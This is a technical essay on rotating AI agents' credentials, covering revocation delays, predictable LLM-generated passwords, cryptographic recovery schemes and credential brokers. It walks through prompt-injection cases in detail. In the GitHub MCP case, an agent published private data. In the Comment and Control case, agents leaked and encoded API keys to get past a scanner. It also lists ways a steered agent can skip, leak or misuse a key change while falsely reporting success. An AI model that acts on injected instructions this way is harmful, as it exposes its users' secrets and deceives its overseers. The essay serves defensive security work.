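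A single refused request is weak evidence that a deleted key has stopped working. In Leon's tests of Google's API keys, 79% of requests still succeeded one minute after deletion in one trial, compared with 5% in another. Leon sent three to five requests a second until none had worked for several minutes. The longest delay in the ten trials was the 23 minutes that Aikido reported, and the median was about 16 minutes. Results also varied by location. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from a machine in the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 32% from one in Southeast Asia.

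The team should therefore repeat the measurement from several places and plan around the longest result. It should also measure again from time to time, since services change. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened Leon's report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

Even a short delay between deleting a key and the service refusing it can give a thief time to create another. Leon cites an earlier finding that AWS accepted deleted access keys for about four seconds, during which they could still create new credentials. The tester should therefore check whether the old key can create others while the service still accepts it. If it can, the harness should look for unfamiliar credentials after the service refuses the old key, because any created in those last seconds would still work after the change.

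## What goes wrong when the agent changes its own secret

So far, ordinary software has changed the credential, following the same steps every time. A team could instead leave the job to the model, for example by telling it to replace its tracker password whenever it finishes work. The model can attempt an unfamiliar password form without anyone writing a script for it. But the bug-fixing agent also reads reports from strangers, who can include their own instructions about passwords in those reports.

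### Who could make the change

To change the tracker password, the model has to read the current one, because the form requires it. It then supplies a new password and saves it where the harness will load it next time. Both passwords pass through the model's context and into any log of the conversation. To change the cloud key, the model runs the provider's key-creation command, reads the new key in the reply and edits the configuration file. It also needs permission to create and delete keys.

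The harness can take the same steps with fixed code between sessions. It handles the same values and needs the same permissions, but none of those values have to enter the model's context. If the model calls a tool named "rotate" and gets back only the word "done", the harness is changing the secret and the model controls only the timing.

An issuer is a separate service that creates and revokes credentials from a machine the agent can't control. The harness proves its identity to the issuer and receives a credential for the session, but it can't create others. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, also has a separate custodian hold each agent's private key. The agent's code can request a signature but never reads the key. Changing the key also ends the agent's active sessions under the old one.

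| Who makes the change | What it must read | What it must be able to do | What an attacker steering the model can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, through a tool call | The old and new credentials | Create, save and delete credentials | Both credentials and the permission to create more |
| The harness | The old and new credentials | Create, save and delete credentials | Anything of the harness's that the model's commands can read or use |
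| A separate issuer | Proof of the harness's identity, and the credentials it issues | Create and revoke credentials | At most the credential for the current session |

The harness's advantage over the model depends on keeping the two apart. If the model can run commands with the same rights as the harness, those commands may be able to read the harness's files and memory.

Some credential changes can't wait for the end of a session. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should lead to revocation, including a detected injection, poisoned memory and an abnormal pattern of calls. A model that is following an attacker's instructions can't be relied on to respond to any of these. Somebody outside the agent therefore needs the power to revoke its credentials, even if the agent makes the routine changes itself.

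### One copied key, or a leak that continues

A stranger with a single copied key loses access at the next change, whichever party makes it. The model is the least dependable of the three, but missing an occasional change does little harm. With hourly changes, a copied key works for an average of 30 minutes after the leak if no changes are missed, about 33 minutes if the model randomly misses one in 20, and 90 minutes if it randomly misses half.

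If an attacker can keep reading the agent's logs, a key created by the model leaks again at every change, because its new value is written to those logs. Moving key changes from the model to the harness helps most in this case, because the attacker won't see the new key as long as the harness keeps it out of the tool results.

A continuing leak may show up in the cloud service's records as requests from an unfamiliar address soon after each change. A single request could come from a server the team had forgotten. But if the same address uses the newest key after three changes in a row, somebody is probably reading the keys as they arrive.

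### What a steered agent can do with the job

An attacker who has injected instructions can get the agent to mishandle the credential change in at least four ways. In each case, the agent can still report that it changed the credential as usual.

| What the agent does | What the service's records show |
|---|---|
| Skips the change | The same key ID and creation date as before, with the key still in use |
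| Makes the change but passes on the new value | One new key, created on time, and perhaps later requests from an unfamiliar address |
| Creates an additional credential | Two creations where the team expected one |
| Locks out the owner | A password change or deletion, then failed logins by the harness |

The harness can catch a skipped change by listing the account's keys and trying the old one, without relying on the model's report.

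If the agent passes the new secret to someone else, the leak is much harder to notice, because the change itself was correct. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the more general problem that a steered agent's credentials remain valid and pass every cryptographic check while the agent carries out someone else's instructions. A full transcript might show the agent sending the secret, but only if the agent sent it in a recognizable form.

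An extra key can look like an unsaved key left by a crash, which the harness normally deletes on restart. Before deleting such a key, the harness should check whether anyone has used it. A key left by a crash should be unused, so any use is a reason to investigate. The list of keys also doesn't include other kinds of credential, such as an SSH key or an approval for another application. To find those, the team has to search the account's audit log for every event that grants access.

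If the agent changes the tracker password without saving it, the owner needs another way in, such as an administrator account or a recovery address, but neither helps if the agent can change it too. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents across the internet, has the same problem with private keys. If an agent's controlling key is lost and no recovery key exists, knowing the agent's identifier isn't enough to regain control, so someone has to intervene from outside or register the agent again. The team should therefore keep a recovery credential that the agent can't read, use or replace.

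Requiring an agent to change its own credentials also gives attackers a plausible pretext for requests that expose them. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested injection attacks on coding agents in real GitHub jobs. In one of its examples, a pull request contains instructions to run a command before reviewing the code and paste the output, which exposes the job's GitHub token. An agent that regularly handles its own keys might have more reason to treat such a request as part of its work.

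The team needs records that the agent can't write. In Ganesan's proposed design, a separate process signs a record of every action it authorizes, using a key the agent never holds. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a later deletion leaves a visible gap. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, but the cloud provider's own log serves much the same purpose, as long as the agent's account can't switch it off.

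### When the attacker controls the machine

An attacker who controls the agent's machine can do all of this even if the model never handles a credential. The harness reads each new key on that machine, so the attacker can read it too. The attacker can also alter the harness to skip a key change, send keys elsewhere or create extra ones, and can falsify the logs kept on the machine.

A separate issuer still limits the damage. It will probably keep issuing credentials to the machine, because the attacker can present the same proof of identity as the harness, but it won't give the attacker the ability to create more. Once the team configures the issuer to refuse the machine, the attacker's access through those credentials ends when the last one expires.

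### The permission to create credentials

An agent that replaces its own key needs permission to create keys, and this permission may be more useful to a thief than the key itself. If the key changes every hour, a stolen copy that can only run tests stops working within the hour. But if the stolen copy can also create keys, the thief can make a new one before the change and keep access afterward, so changing the key no longer limits how long the exposure lasts.

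The permission may also widen access. On AWS, the command that creates an access key accepts the name of the user who will own it. Unless the permission covers only the caller's own keys, its holder can create a key for an administrator and gain that person's rights. In the eight-minute AWS intrusion that Sysdig investigated, the attackers altered a program so that it created access keys for an account with administrator rights.

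A policy that limits the agent to its own user name prevents this widening, but it doesn't prevent the extra key. AWS's limit of two keys per user helps a little, because an unexpected key fills the second slot and makes the next scheduled change fail. The team should treat that failure as a possible sign of theft.

On many sites, anyone who can log in with a password can also change it, so the team can't withhold that right from the agent. A refresh token, by contrast, can normally produce only its successor and access tokens with the same permissions or fewer. It is therefore the safest of the three for the harness to replace by itself, although someone who steals the newest token can still use it before the harness does.

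Ganesan's design keeps every credential that can produce tokens away from the model. A team can do the same with ordinary API keys by giving the agent a key that cannot create other keys and having a program on another machine issue the replacements.

### Passwords that models write

Some services, such as the old issue tracker, let the user choose the password. Fluid Passwords used a random generator for this. A model asked for a password may write one itself, and language models are poor at this because they produce likely text, while a good password is one of a huge number of equally likely strings.

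In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular measured how poor LLM-generated passwords are. It asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in each of 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords, one of which appeared 18 times. All 50 contained the characters L, 9, m, 2, $ and #, while most letters of the alphabet never appeared. Schneier (2026) brought the study to a wider audience in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*.

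Irregular then estimated that Claude's 16-character passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, based on how often each character appeared at each position. A random password of that length from a set of 70 characters would have about 98 bits. For one 20-character password from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Irregular estimated about 20 bits from the probabilities the model assigned to possible characters as it wrote. A random password of that length would have more than 120. A thief could find a 20-bit password in about a million guesses. The passwords from Fluid Passwords have only 12 characters but nearly 79 bits.

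Entropy understates the danger for an agent that changes its password often. If one value comes up 36% of the time, a thief's first guess has a 36% chance of being right, and locking the account after five wrong guesses wouldn't prevent that. About 13% of changes would also replace that value with itself, leaving the password the same. A thief who had copied it could wait for it to return, which has an 89% chance of happening within five changes. These figures assume that each session repeats Irregular's short prompt in a fresh conversation, and they rest on a small sample of 50 conversations. But even a much lower rate of repetition would undermine rotation.

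Raising the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely text, doesn't solve the problem. The main test used a temperature of 0.7. At Claude's maximum of 1.0, the most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

Coding agents can avoid the weakness by running the operating system's random number generator, and Irregular found that some did. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically used it when asked to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes used the generator and sometimes wrote the password itself, reasoning that the result was strong. Models released since these tests in early 2026 may use the generator more reliably. A team can avoid relying on the agent's choice by having the harness call the generator directly.

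The harness can generate the new password, submit it and save it without showing it to the model. If the model runs the generator through a tool call instead, the password is still random, but the tool's output puts it in the model's context. Secrets invented by the model are rarely a problem for commercial API keys, because the service chooses those, but coding agents do invent keys for software they are building. Irregular found such keys and database passwords in code that agents had written.

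### Why reuse detection stays silent

Reuse detection raises an alarm when a service receives a refresh token it has already replaced. An agent steered by an attacker doesn't trigger this alarm, because the harness presents each refresh token once and in order, and the attacker's requests use the agent's current access token.

An attacker who watches the agent's logs can also avoid the alarm by using each new access token and not using the refresh tokens. If the logs also contain the refresh tokens, the attacker can wait until the agent finishes and then exchange the newest one. The service accepts the exchange because it has not yet replaced that token. The harness can prevent this by revoking the token at the end of the session, if it does so before the attacker exchanges it.

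Attackers can also obtain their own tokens. De Ryck, in *Breaking and Securing OAuth 2.0 in Frontends*, describes how malicious code in a web page can use the victim's existing login to request a fresh set. These tokens are independent of the application's, so replacing the application's doesn't affect them. Tying tokens to a private key doesn't help, because the attacker can supply their own key when requesting them. Similarly, if an attacker steers an agent that is logged in to the code host through a browser, the agent might approve a new connection for the attacker.

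The IETF draft on OAuth in browser applications covers four attacks that closely match the agent's situation: stealing tokens once, stealing them persistently, acquiring new tokens, and sending requests through the victim's own browser. Reuse detection helps mainly against one-time theft. To catch the others, the team has to look for unfamiliar addresses, new approvals and requests that don't fit the agent's task.

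### The GitHub MCP injection of 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) first described the attack on GitHub's MCP server and demonstrated it with accounts set up for the purpose. The victim had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. An outsider posted an issue in the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it.

The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue and copied information from the private repositories into a public pull request, including the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop, the application running the agent, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

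Changing the token at every session would have made no difference, because the attacker didn't take the token and the agent read the private data and published it within one session. Even a token that lasted only a few minutes would probably have been enough for the attack. GitHub's records would show the user's own account reading its own repositories and opening a pull request.

Narrower permissions would have helped. Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing such limits, proposed letting an agent work with only one repository per session. An issuer could do this by giving each session a token for a single repository, so that an agent reading public issues couldn't open private code. The protection comes from the token's scope, and the start of a session is a convenient time to set it. However, the agent couldn't do a task that needs two repositories.

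In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added secret scanning to its MCP server for tool calls involving public repositories, partly to keep injected instructions from causing credential leaks. Such a scanner looks for strings that resemble keys, so it wouldn't detect other private data, such as someone's salary.

### Comment and Control, 2026

In the Comment and Control attacks, by contrast, the credentials themselves leaked. The researcher Aonan Guan published the first report on 15 April 2026, and ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces it. Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University hijacked three agents that run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

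The injected text was in a pull-request title for Claude and in issues or comments for Gemini and Copilot. The stolen secrets also came back through GitHub. Claude's output appeared in a comment on the pull request and, according to SecurityWeek, could also appear in the job's log. Gemini posted its API key in a public comment, and Copilot added a file to a pull request.

Copilot's harness removed sensitive values from the environment of the commands the model ran, but kept them in the environments of its own processes, which those commands could read. The agent disclosed four credentials this way. A scanner checked the file containing them before Copilot uploaded it, but missed them because the agent had encoded them. If the harness had been replacing its own keys, the commands could have read the new ones too.

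The leaked secrets included both long-lived and per-session credentials. The stored keys for Anthropic's and Google's models would work until a maintainer replaced them. GitHub's own job token, GITHUB_TOKEN, already changes every session because GitHub creates a new one for each job and stops accepting it when the job ends. An outsider who found the secrets in a comment an hour after the job ended could still have used the model keys, but not GITHUB_TOKEN.

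Rotating those keys every session would therefore have shortened the thief's access considerably, but it wouldn't have stopped a thief who acted during the job or got the agent to act instead. The attack was also easy to repeat wherever a pull request or issue started the agent automatically, because each new one could give the thief another working credential.

A job that replaced its own API key would have needed a second, more powerful credential, because GITHUB_TOKEN can't update the repository's stored secrets. That credential would have been in the same environment as the secrets that leaked. Exchanging GitHub's signed identity token for a short-lived token from the model company would have avoided both the stored key and the extra credential.

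In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) later searched more widely for the same weakness and found 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack. A workflow was vulnerable if outside text reached the model's prompt, credentials were available while the agent ran, and the agent could read and disclose them. Rotation removes none of these conditions and only limits how long a disclosed credential works.

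The companies' early fixes were partial. Anthropic blocked the command used in Guan's demonstration, but Guan noted that another command gave the same result. He recommended listing the few tools an agent may use instead of listing the ones it may not use. Microsoft also found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted text.

Teams should test their own setup in a real job rather than a simulation. Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attack scenarios in temporary GitHub repositories, and at least one serious attack worked against each of the four AI providers they tested. One attack succeeded because the standard step that downloads a repository's code also writes GITHUB_TOKEN into a configuration file. They then ran three simulated tests on 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which actually worked. The best simulation missed 10 of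 the 14 and the other two missed all of them, because none reproduced details such as that file. A simulated test of key replacement could miss leftover copies of a key in the same way.

### When self-rotation is still worth doing

The best reason for an agent's own software to change its credentials is that this makes every old copy useless, including those in backups the team has forgotten. Nobody can be sure of deleting every copy from an agent's logs and memory. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), whose company sells a vault that hides keys from agents, conclude in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that rotation remains necessary even with such a vault.

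Hosted platforms can leak many keys at once. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, the company disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets stored for its customers' applications, and it advised affected customers to replace them. A customer whose software changed its keys at every session would have had little to replace, provided the intruder could no longer access the stored secrets.

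Some services also offer no better option. The bug-fixing agent's tracker, for example, has no OAuth, no expiring tokens and no separate permission for changing passwords, so the team can either let software change the password through the web form or leave it unchanged for months. If the form works reliably, changing the password is better, even though it can't stop a steered agent.

The harness should change the secret after it has stopped the model and every program the model started, so that instructions injected during the session can't interfere. The team should keep the tracker's administrator account off the agent's machine and give the agent an ordinary account that can't delete reports or manage other users.

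## When a compromised party can recover by changing its keys

Suppose an attacker controlled the bug-fixing agent's machine last week, copied every secret on it and has since lost access. The team wants to know whether changing the keys will shut the attacker out. Cryptographers have studied this question since at least 1981, mostly for people logging in to computers and for computers that exchange signed messages. Their work does not cover AI agents, but it identifies conditions that any change of keys has to meet.

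### When the thief can compute the next secret

Suppose a program computes each session's secret from the previous one by a fixed rule, Sᵢ₊₁ = f(Sᵢ), where Sᵢ is the secret for session i. Anyone who has copied Sᵢ and knows the rule can compute every later secret. Changing the secret more often doesn't help, because the thief can apply the rule as often as the owner does.

The scheme in Lamport's *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (1981) changes the password at every login and has this same weakness. It protects against someone who listens on the line or reads the system's password file. It uses a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The user picks a random secret x, applies F to it 1,000 times, and gives the result, F¹⁰⁰⁰(x), to the system.

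The user's first password is F⁹⁹⁹(x). The system applies F to it once, checks that the result matches the stored value, and then stores the password to check the next one, F⁹⁹⁸(x). An eavesdropper who records F⁹⁹⁹(x) can't reuse it to log in and would have to reverse F to find the next password. According to Lamport's note on the paper, the design became the basis of S/KEY, a login system from the research company Bellcore.

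All of this protection depends on keeping x secret, because a thief who copies x can compute all 1,000 passwords. The six-digit codes in authenticator apps have the same weakness. They change every 30 seconds, but they all come from one stored seed, so a thief who copies the seed from an agent's machine can produce every later code.

### Getting a fresh secret to the service

A thief can't work out a new, randomly chosen secret from anything they have copied. But the service has to receive either the new secret or a value for checking it, and an attacker may be able to read that message or send a different one in the owner's name.

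Lamport considered a scheme in which the user logs in with the current password and then sends the value for checking the next one, which is close to what Fluid Passwords does. He rejected it as "not robust", because a communication failure or an intruder could prevent the system from learning the right value. The design based on x avoids this problem because the user fixes the whole sequence in advance, so nobody can take over the account or permanently lock out the user by tampering with the connection.

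A party whose key sequence is fixed in advance can't recover after someone steals the seed. A sequence of fresh random values makes recovery possible, but an intruder who interferes with one update may take over the account.

Lamport's design also needs a new x after 1,000 logins, and preferably sooner. The user must then deliver a new F¹⁰⁰⁰(x) by a tamper-proof method, such as carrying it to the computer center. A copy of the old x doesn't help a thief at this step, because the delivery doesn't rely on it.

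Anderson (2002), in *Two Remarks on Public Key Cryptology*, describes two ways for a pair of computers to recover over an ordinary connection. They can compute each new shared key from the old key and the messages they have exchanged since the last change:

Kᵢ₊₁ = h(Kᵢ, M₁, M₂, …),

where h is a one-way function. A thief who has copied Kᵢ loses track as soon as the computers exchange one message that the thief neither sees nor guesses. Anderson calls this fragile, because the computers can easily get out of step, although payment terminals in Australia used a variant.

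The stronger method is Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each side picks a secret random number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each side combines its own number with the value it received, and both get the same key. Someone who records every message can't compute that key. However, an attacker who can replace messages in transit can run a separate exchange with each side, so each side also needs a way to check who the other is.

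An agent's connection to its cloud provider normally uses encryption of this kind already. The danger is that the new API key leaks after it arrives, for example through the agent's logs.

### Protecting the past with forward security

A digital signature is a value that someone computes with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Anderson proposed forward-secure signatures in 1997. *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes a scheme in which the owner updates the private key at regular intervals while the public key stays the same. A thief who takes the current private key can't forge signatures for earlier periods. Bellare and Miner proved this assuming that factoring large numbers is hard and treating the scheme's hash function as perfectly random.

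The thief can still forge signatures for the current period and all later ones, because the stolen key is enough to compute the next key. The name "forward security" is therefore confusing, since it refers to protecting past periods. Anderson preferred to call that "backward security" and to reserve "forward security" for protecting future periods, but Bellare and Miner's usage is now standard.

Forward security barely limits what a thief can do in an agent's accounts, because services accept only current requests, which the thief can still make. It could help protect the signed records of the agent's actions in Ganesan's design. If the process that signs those records used a forward-secure key, an attacker who took over the process today could sign false records from now on but couldn't forge last week's.

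### Adding a helper with key insulation

Protecting later periods requires something the thief didn't steal. In *Key-Insulated Public Key Cryptosystems* (2002), Dodis, Katz and colleagues divide the work between an ordinary device that uses the keys every day and that thieves may break into, and a physically secure helper that takes part only in updates. Their main example is a device that decrypts messages.

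The helper holds a master key, SK\*. At the start of period i it computes a partial key, SK′ᵢ, and sends it to the device. The device combines the partial key with its previous key, SKᵢ₋₁, to produce SKᵢ, and then erases SK′ᵢ and SKᵢ₋₁. The public key that others use to encrypt messages never changes.

Dodis and colleagues call a scheme (t, N)-key-insulated if an attacker can steal the device's keys for any t of the N periods and still learn nothing about messages from the other N − t. For example, with daily keys for a year and t = 10, an attacker who steals ten days' keys can read the messages from those days, but messages from the other 355 days stay secret, including those sent after the theft. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker steals an eleventh key.

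The limit exists because the keys for different periods share components. One of the constructions starts with a pool of ordinary keys and gives each period a different subset. The sender splits each message so that reading it takes every key in that period's subset. With a pool of four keys, the six possible pairs can serve six periods. A thief who steals one pair can't read any other period's messages. But a thief who steals two pairs, such as {1, 2} and {1, 3}, also has {2, 3} and can read a third period's messages. Larger pools can tolerate more thefts.

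A break-in during an update exposes both the old key and the new one, so it counts as two periods. An attacker who stays on the device through three updates in a row uses up four of the t periods.

If someone steals only the master key, SK\*, a *strongly* key-insulated scheme remains secure in every period, because the thief also needs a key from the device, SKᵢ. A thief who has SK\* and any one SKᵢ can compute all the later keys. The helper, which holds SK\*, therefore gives no protection if it runs on the machine it is supposed to protect.

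*Strong key-insulated signature schemes* (2002), by the same researchers, extends the design to signatures, which are closer to what an agent needs to prove its identity. An agent's issuer resembles the helper, but it can avoid the limit of t periods by creating each session's token independently. A thief who has stolen a hundred tokens then learns nothing from them about the next one.

However, Dodis and colleagues assume that a separate protocol ensures the helper is communicating with the real device and gives out only one key per period. After a break-in, a thief may hold everything the device would use to identify itself, so the helper needs another way to tell the device from the thief.

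### Recovering after the attacker has learned everything

Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt (2016), in *On Post-Compromise Security*, asked whether anyone can communicate securely with a party whose secrets an attacker already knows. A protocol provides post-compromise security if Alice still has some guarantee about her communication with Bob after an attacker has compromised his secrets. Garratt (2018) develops the proofs in detail in a doctoral thesis, *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*.

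No stateless protocol can provide this guarantee once the attacker has Bob's long-term key. In a stateless protocol, each session uses only long-term keys, public information and new random numbers, with nothing carried over from earlier sessions. An attacker with Bob's long-term key can therefore do every computation Bob would do. Bob's new random numbers don't help, because the attacker can generate its own and Alice can't tell them from Bob's.

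There are two ways around this result. The first applies when the attacker could use Bob's key for a while but never copied it, perhaps because it was inside a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. Security can return when the attacker loses access, but only if each signature covers a random number that Alice chose for that session. Otherwise the attacker can collect signatures in advance and use them later. Garratt found this weakness in OPTLS, a proposal for version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. An attacker with brief access to a server's signing key could have used it to sign a temporary key, then impersonated the server after losing access.

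If the attacker did copy the long-term key, Alice and Bob can recover by carrying a secret from each session into the next. In session i they use an exchange such as Diffie–Hellman to agree on a fresh value, σ. They combine it with the secret from the previous session, ISᵢ₋₁, to get

session key = KDF(σ, ISᵢ₋₁, 0) and ISᵢ = KDF(σ, ISᵢ₋₁, 1),

where KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys. An attacker who knows Bob's long-term key and ISᵢ₋₁ still can't compute ISᵢ without σ. If Alice and Bob complete one session that the attacker doesn't interfere with, and σ stays secret, the attacker's copies are no longer enough to impersonate Bob.

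An attacker who has Bob's current IS can start a session with Alice before that session happens. Alice and the attacker then replace the old secret with a new one that Bob doesn't have. This locks Bob out permanently, unless the attacker stays between Alice and Bob in every later session to hide the change. Bob's failed login reveals the theft, as a failed login does when a thief changes a password or exchanges a refresh token before its owner does.

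Carrying secrets between sessions also makes accidents more serious. Garratt proves that if each side sends only one message per session, an attacker who briefly disrupts the network can leave Alice and Bob permanently unable to communicate. A longer protocol avoids this by having Bob keep both the old secret and a possible new one until a message from Alice proves that she has switched. A harness follows the same principle when it keeps an old API key valid until every program has the new one.

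Recovery procedures can undo the benefit of changing keys. TextSecure, the messaging app that preceded Signal, updated its shared secrets continually, but it let anyone with a user's long-term key register a new device in that user's name. A thief could therefore do so even after the user's existing devices had recovered. Cremers, Medinger and Naska (2024) proved in *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* that a system that has to keep working after certain kinds of data loss can't give its users full post-compromise security.

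Agents often lose data, for example when a temporary machine shuts down before saving its newest refresh token. If the harness can log in again with an older secret from the same machine, a thief who copied that secret probably can too.

### Deciding whose new key is genuine

Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg (2000), in *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-Ins*, studied how a computer can prove its identity again after an attacker has copied its keys and left. In their model, several computers exchange signed messages and choose new signing keys at regular intervals. They write that it "will not do" for a computer to announce its new key by signing it with the old one. An attacker with the old key can sign a different new key and announce that instead.

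The victim might not notice that it is being impersonated. Suppose the attacker blocks the messages between computer N and the others, then impersonates N to them. N could ask the others to confirm which key they received, but the attacker may have replaced their public keys in N's memory during the break-in, and could then forge the confirmations.

Canetti and colleagues solve this by having the other computers certify the new key. N chooses a key at random, and the group jointly signs a certificate that the key belongs to N for that period. Each computer holds only a share of the group's signing key, so an attacker who breaks into a few of them can't sign certificates alone. The group issues at most one certificate per computer in each period. If the attacker gets the certificate in N's name, N can't get one for its own key and raises an alert.

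The solution requires several limits on the attacker:

- The attacker can break into only a minority of the computers in any period, and can interfere with only a limited number of the connections between them.
- The attacker can't change the recovery program or the group's public key, both of which each computer keeps in read-only memory. N can therefore check a certificate even if the attacker has altered everything else it stores.
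- The new key has to come from fresh randomness. A generator whose seed was on the machine during the break-in won't do, for the same reason that a stolen x defeats Lamport's passwords.

### Applying the conditions to an agent

These results suggest four conditions for an agent's recovery. The table applies them to the three parties that might carry out the change.

| Condition | The model changes the credential | The harness changes it | A separate issuer supplies it |
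|---|---|---|---|
| The thief can't compute the new value | Met if the value is random | Met if the value is random | Met if the value is random |
| The attacker can't see the new value | Fails if the attacker can read the model's context or logs | Fails if the attacker controls the machine | Fails if the attacker controls the machine |
| The service can distinguish the owner's request from the thief's | Fails if the old credential is enough to authorize the change | Fails if the old credential is enough to authorize the change | Depends on how the harness proves its identity to the issuer |
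| The attacker can't alter how the change happens | Fails if injected text steers the model | Fails if the attacker controls the machine | Met on the issuer's side if the attacker can't reach it |

A password change on the old issue tracker can meet three of these conditions and fail the other. Suppose a thief has copied the tracker password but has no access to the agent's machine. The harness generates a random new password, which the thief can't compute, and sends it over an encrypted connection, so the thief can't see it. Nobody has altered the harness. But the tracker accepts a new password from anyone who presents the old one, and as Lamport observed, a system can't distinguish two people who present the same password.

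The result then depends on whether the harness or the thief changes the password first. FlipIt assumes that every defensive move restores control. For the tracker, this is true only while the old password still works for the owner. An administrator can avoid this race by resetting the password from another machine, since the reset doesn't require the old password.

An issuer can do the same for services that accept its tokens, but only if the harness proves its identity with something the thief doesn't have. Suppose the harness identifies itself with a client secret in a file, and last week's attacker copied that file. The team rebuilds the machine on Monday and restores the file. On Tuesday the attacker presents the client secret from another computer, and the issuer returns a new, random, short-lived token. The issuer is working correctly, but it relies on an old secret that the attacker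 also has.

If the cloud platform confirms the machine's identity instead, the attacker's copied files are useless on another computer. The issuer can accept the rebuilt machine and refuse the old one. But this evidence shows only which machine or job made the request, not whether an attacker is controlling it. GitHub's identity token, for example, stays the same even if injected text has hijacked the agent inside the job.

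A clean session therefore has to start from software that the attacker couldn't change, which serves the same purpose as Canetti and colleagues' read-only memory. The text an agent reads must be clean too, because it also affects what the model does. If the attacker left instructions in the agent's memory store, an agent that loads the store on a rebuilt machine may follow them and misuse its new credential. The team should start the agent with an empty memory store or one from before the break-in, and remove the bug report or other material that carried the instructions.

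The issuer can also adapt the rule of one certificate per period by issuing only one credential for each scheduled session. If an attacker obtains it first, the issuer refuses the harness's request, and the team can treat the refusal as a sign of possible theft. A harness that crashes and asks again would also be refused, so someone outside the machine has to check what happened before approving another credential.

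## Keeping the secret away from the agent

An agent that gets a new credential every session still holds that credential while it works, so a script can print it into a log. A team can leave the agent with nothing worth copying by using a credential broker, which keeps the real credential in a separate process, or a key-bound token, which works only for someone who also has the matching private key. Both protect against theft, but an agent can still misuse its access after reading injected instructions, so the team also has to limit what the agent may do.

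### Following one request through a broker

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses it can reach. The team gives the cloud API key to a broker outside the sandbox and tells the broker the one address where it may use the key. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would normally contain the key contains a placeholder, a string with no value to anyone. A request to run the tests then goes through four steps:

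1. The model asks for a test run, and the harness prepares a request with the placeholder where the key would go.
2. The request reaches the broker, because the sandbox's network settings block every other route out.
3. The broker checks the destination. If it is the cloud service's address, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
4. The cloud service receives an ordinary request with a valid key, and the broker passes its reply back to the agent.

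Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* and Docker's *Manage credentials* describe this arrangement. In the version Kenney and colleagues describe, the agent names a connector (a stored record of a service's address and credential), and the broker adds the credential to requests for that address.

The fixed destination defeats the simplest prompt injection. If an attacker plants a bug report with instructions to send the agent's key to the attacker's server, the server receives only a useless placeholder. Someone who reads the agent's logs also finds only the placeholder.

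The broker should also replace the placeholder only in the request's headers, which normally carry credentials. Anthropic's broker replaces it in the body too by default. This is riskier because the agent often fills the body with material it is working on. A steered agent could post a public comment containing the placeholder for its code-host token, and the broker would then write the real token into the comment.

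Some credentials don't suit this design. Programs that use AWS access keys never send the secret, but use it to compute a signature for each request. A program that has only the placeholder computes the wrong signature, and AWS refuses the request. Logins are also awkward. A broker could submit the password for the old issue tracker, but the tracker would reply with a session cookie. Anthropic's broker doesn't hide secrets in replies, so the cookie would reach the sandbox, where it could leak. For similar exchanges, Anthropic advises customers to obtain the token outside the sandbox and store it in the vault.

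Encryption is a further obstacle, because a broker can't add a header to a request it can't read. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely gives two solutions. The broker can decrypt each request and encrypt it again, which requires the sandbox to trust the broker's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can call a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. Anthropic also warns that some programs ignore the setting that directs traffic through a broker, so the team has to redirect or block their connections at the network level.

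A broker makes rotation easier, since the team has one copy to replace instead of one in every agent's environment. Anthropic's broker rereads its credentials periodically, so a new key takes effect in running sessions without a restart, and the old key doesn't have to stay valid until a three-hour session ends. But a broker gathers many credentials in one place, as Drift did, and someone who breaks into it can copy them all, though rotation still limits how long those copies work.

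### Sixteen probes of one broker

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. They ran code in the product's sandbox and tried to find the credential or send it somewhere it shouldn't go. The code had access to a GitHub connector in one experiment and, in the other, to a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They set the expected result of each test beforehand.

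GitHub answered a request that needed a login even though the code supplied no credential, so the broker must have added one. This check mattered because a sandbox with no network access would also have passed every test for leaks. The code found no secret in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs often keep credentials. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive returned no credential. OpenAI's API refused a request because it had no credential, which suggests that the broker did not attach the GitHub token to requests for other addresses.

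All 16 probes, covering seven kinds of control, gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work. The broker put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the request URL, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, but an agent that depended on this connector would have had no data. A team should test each connection with a real request before relying on it.

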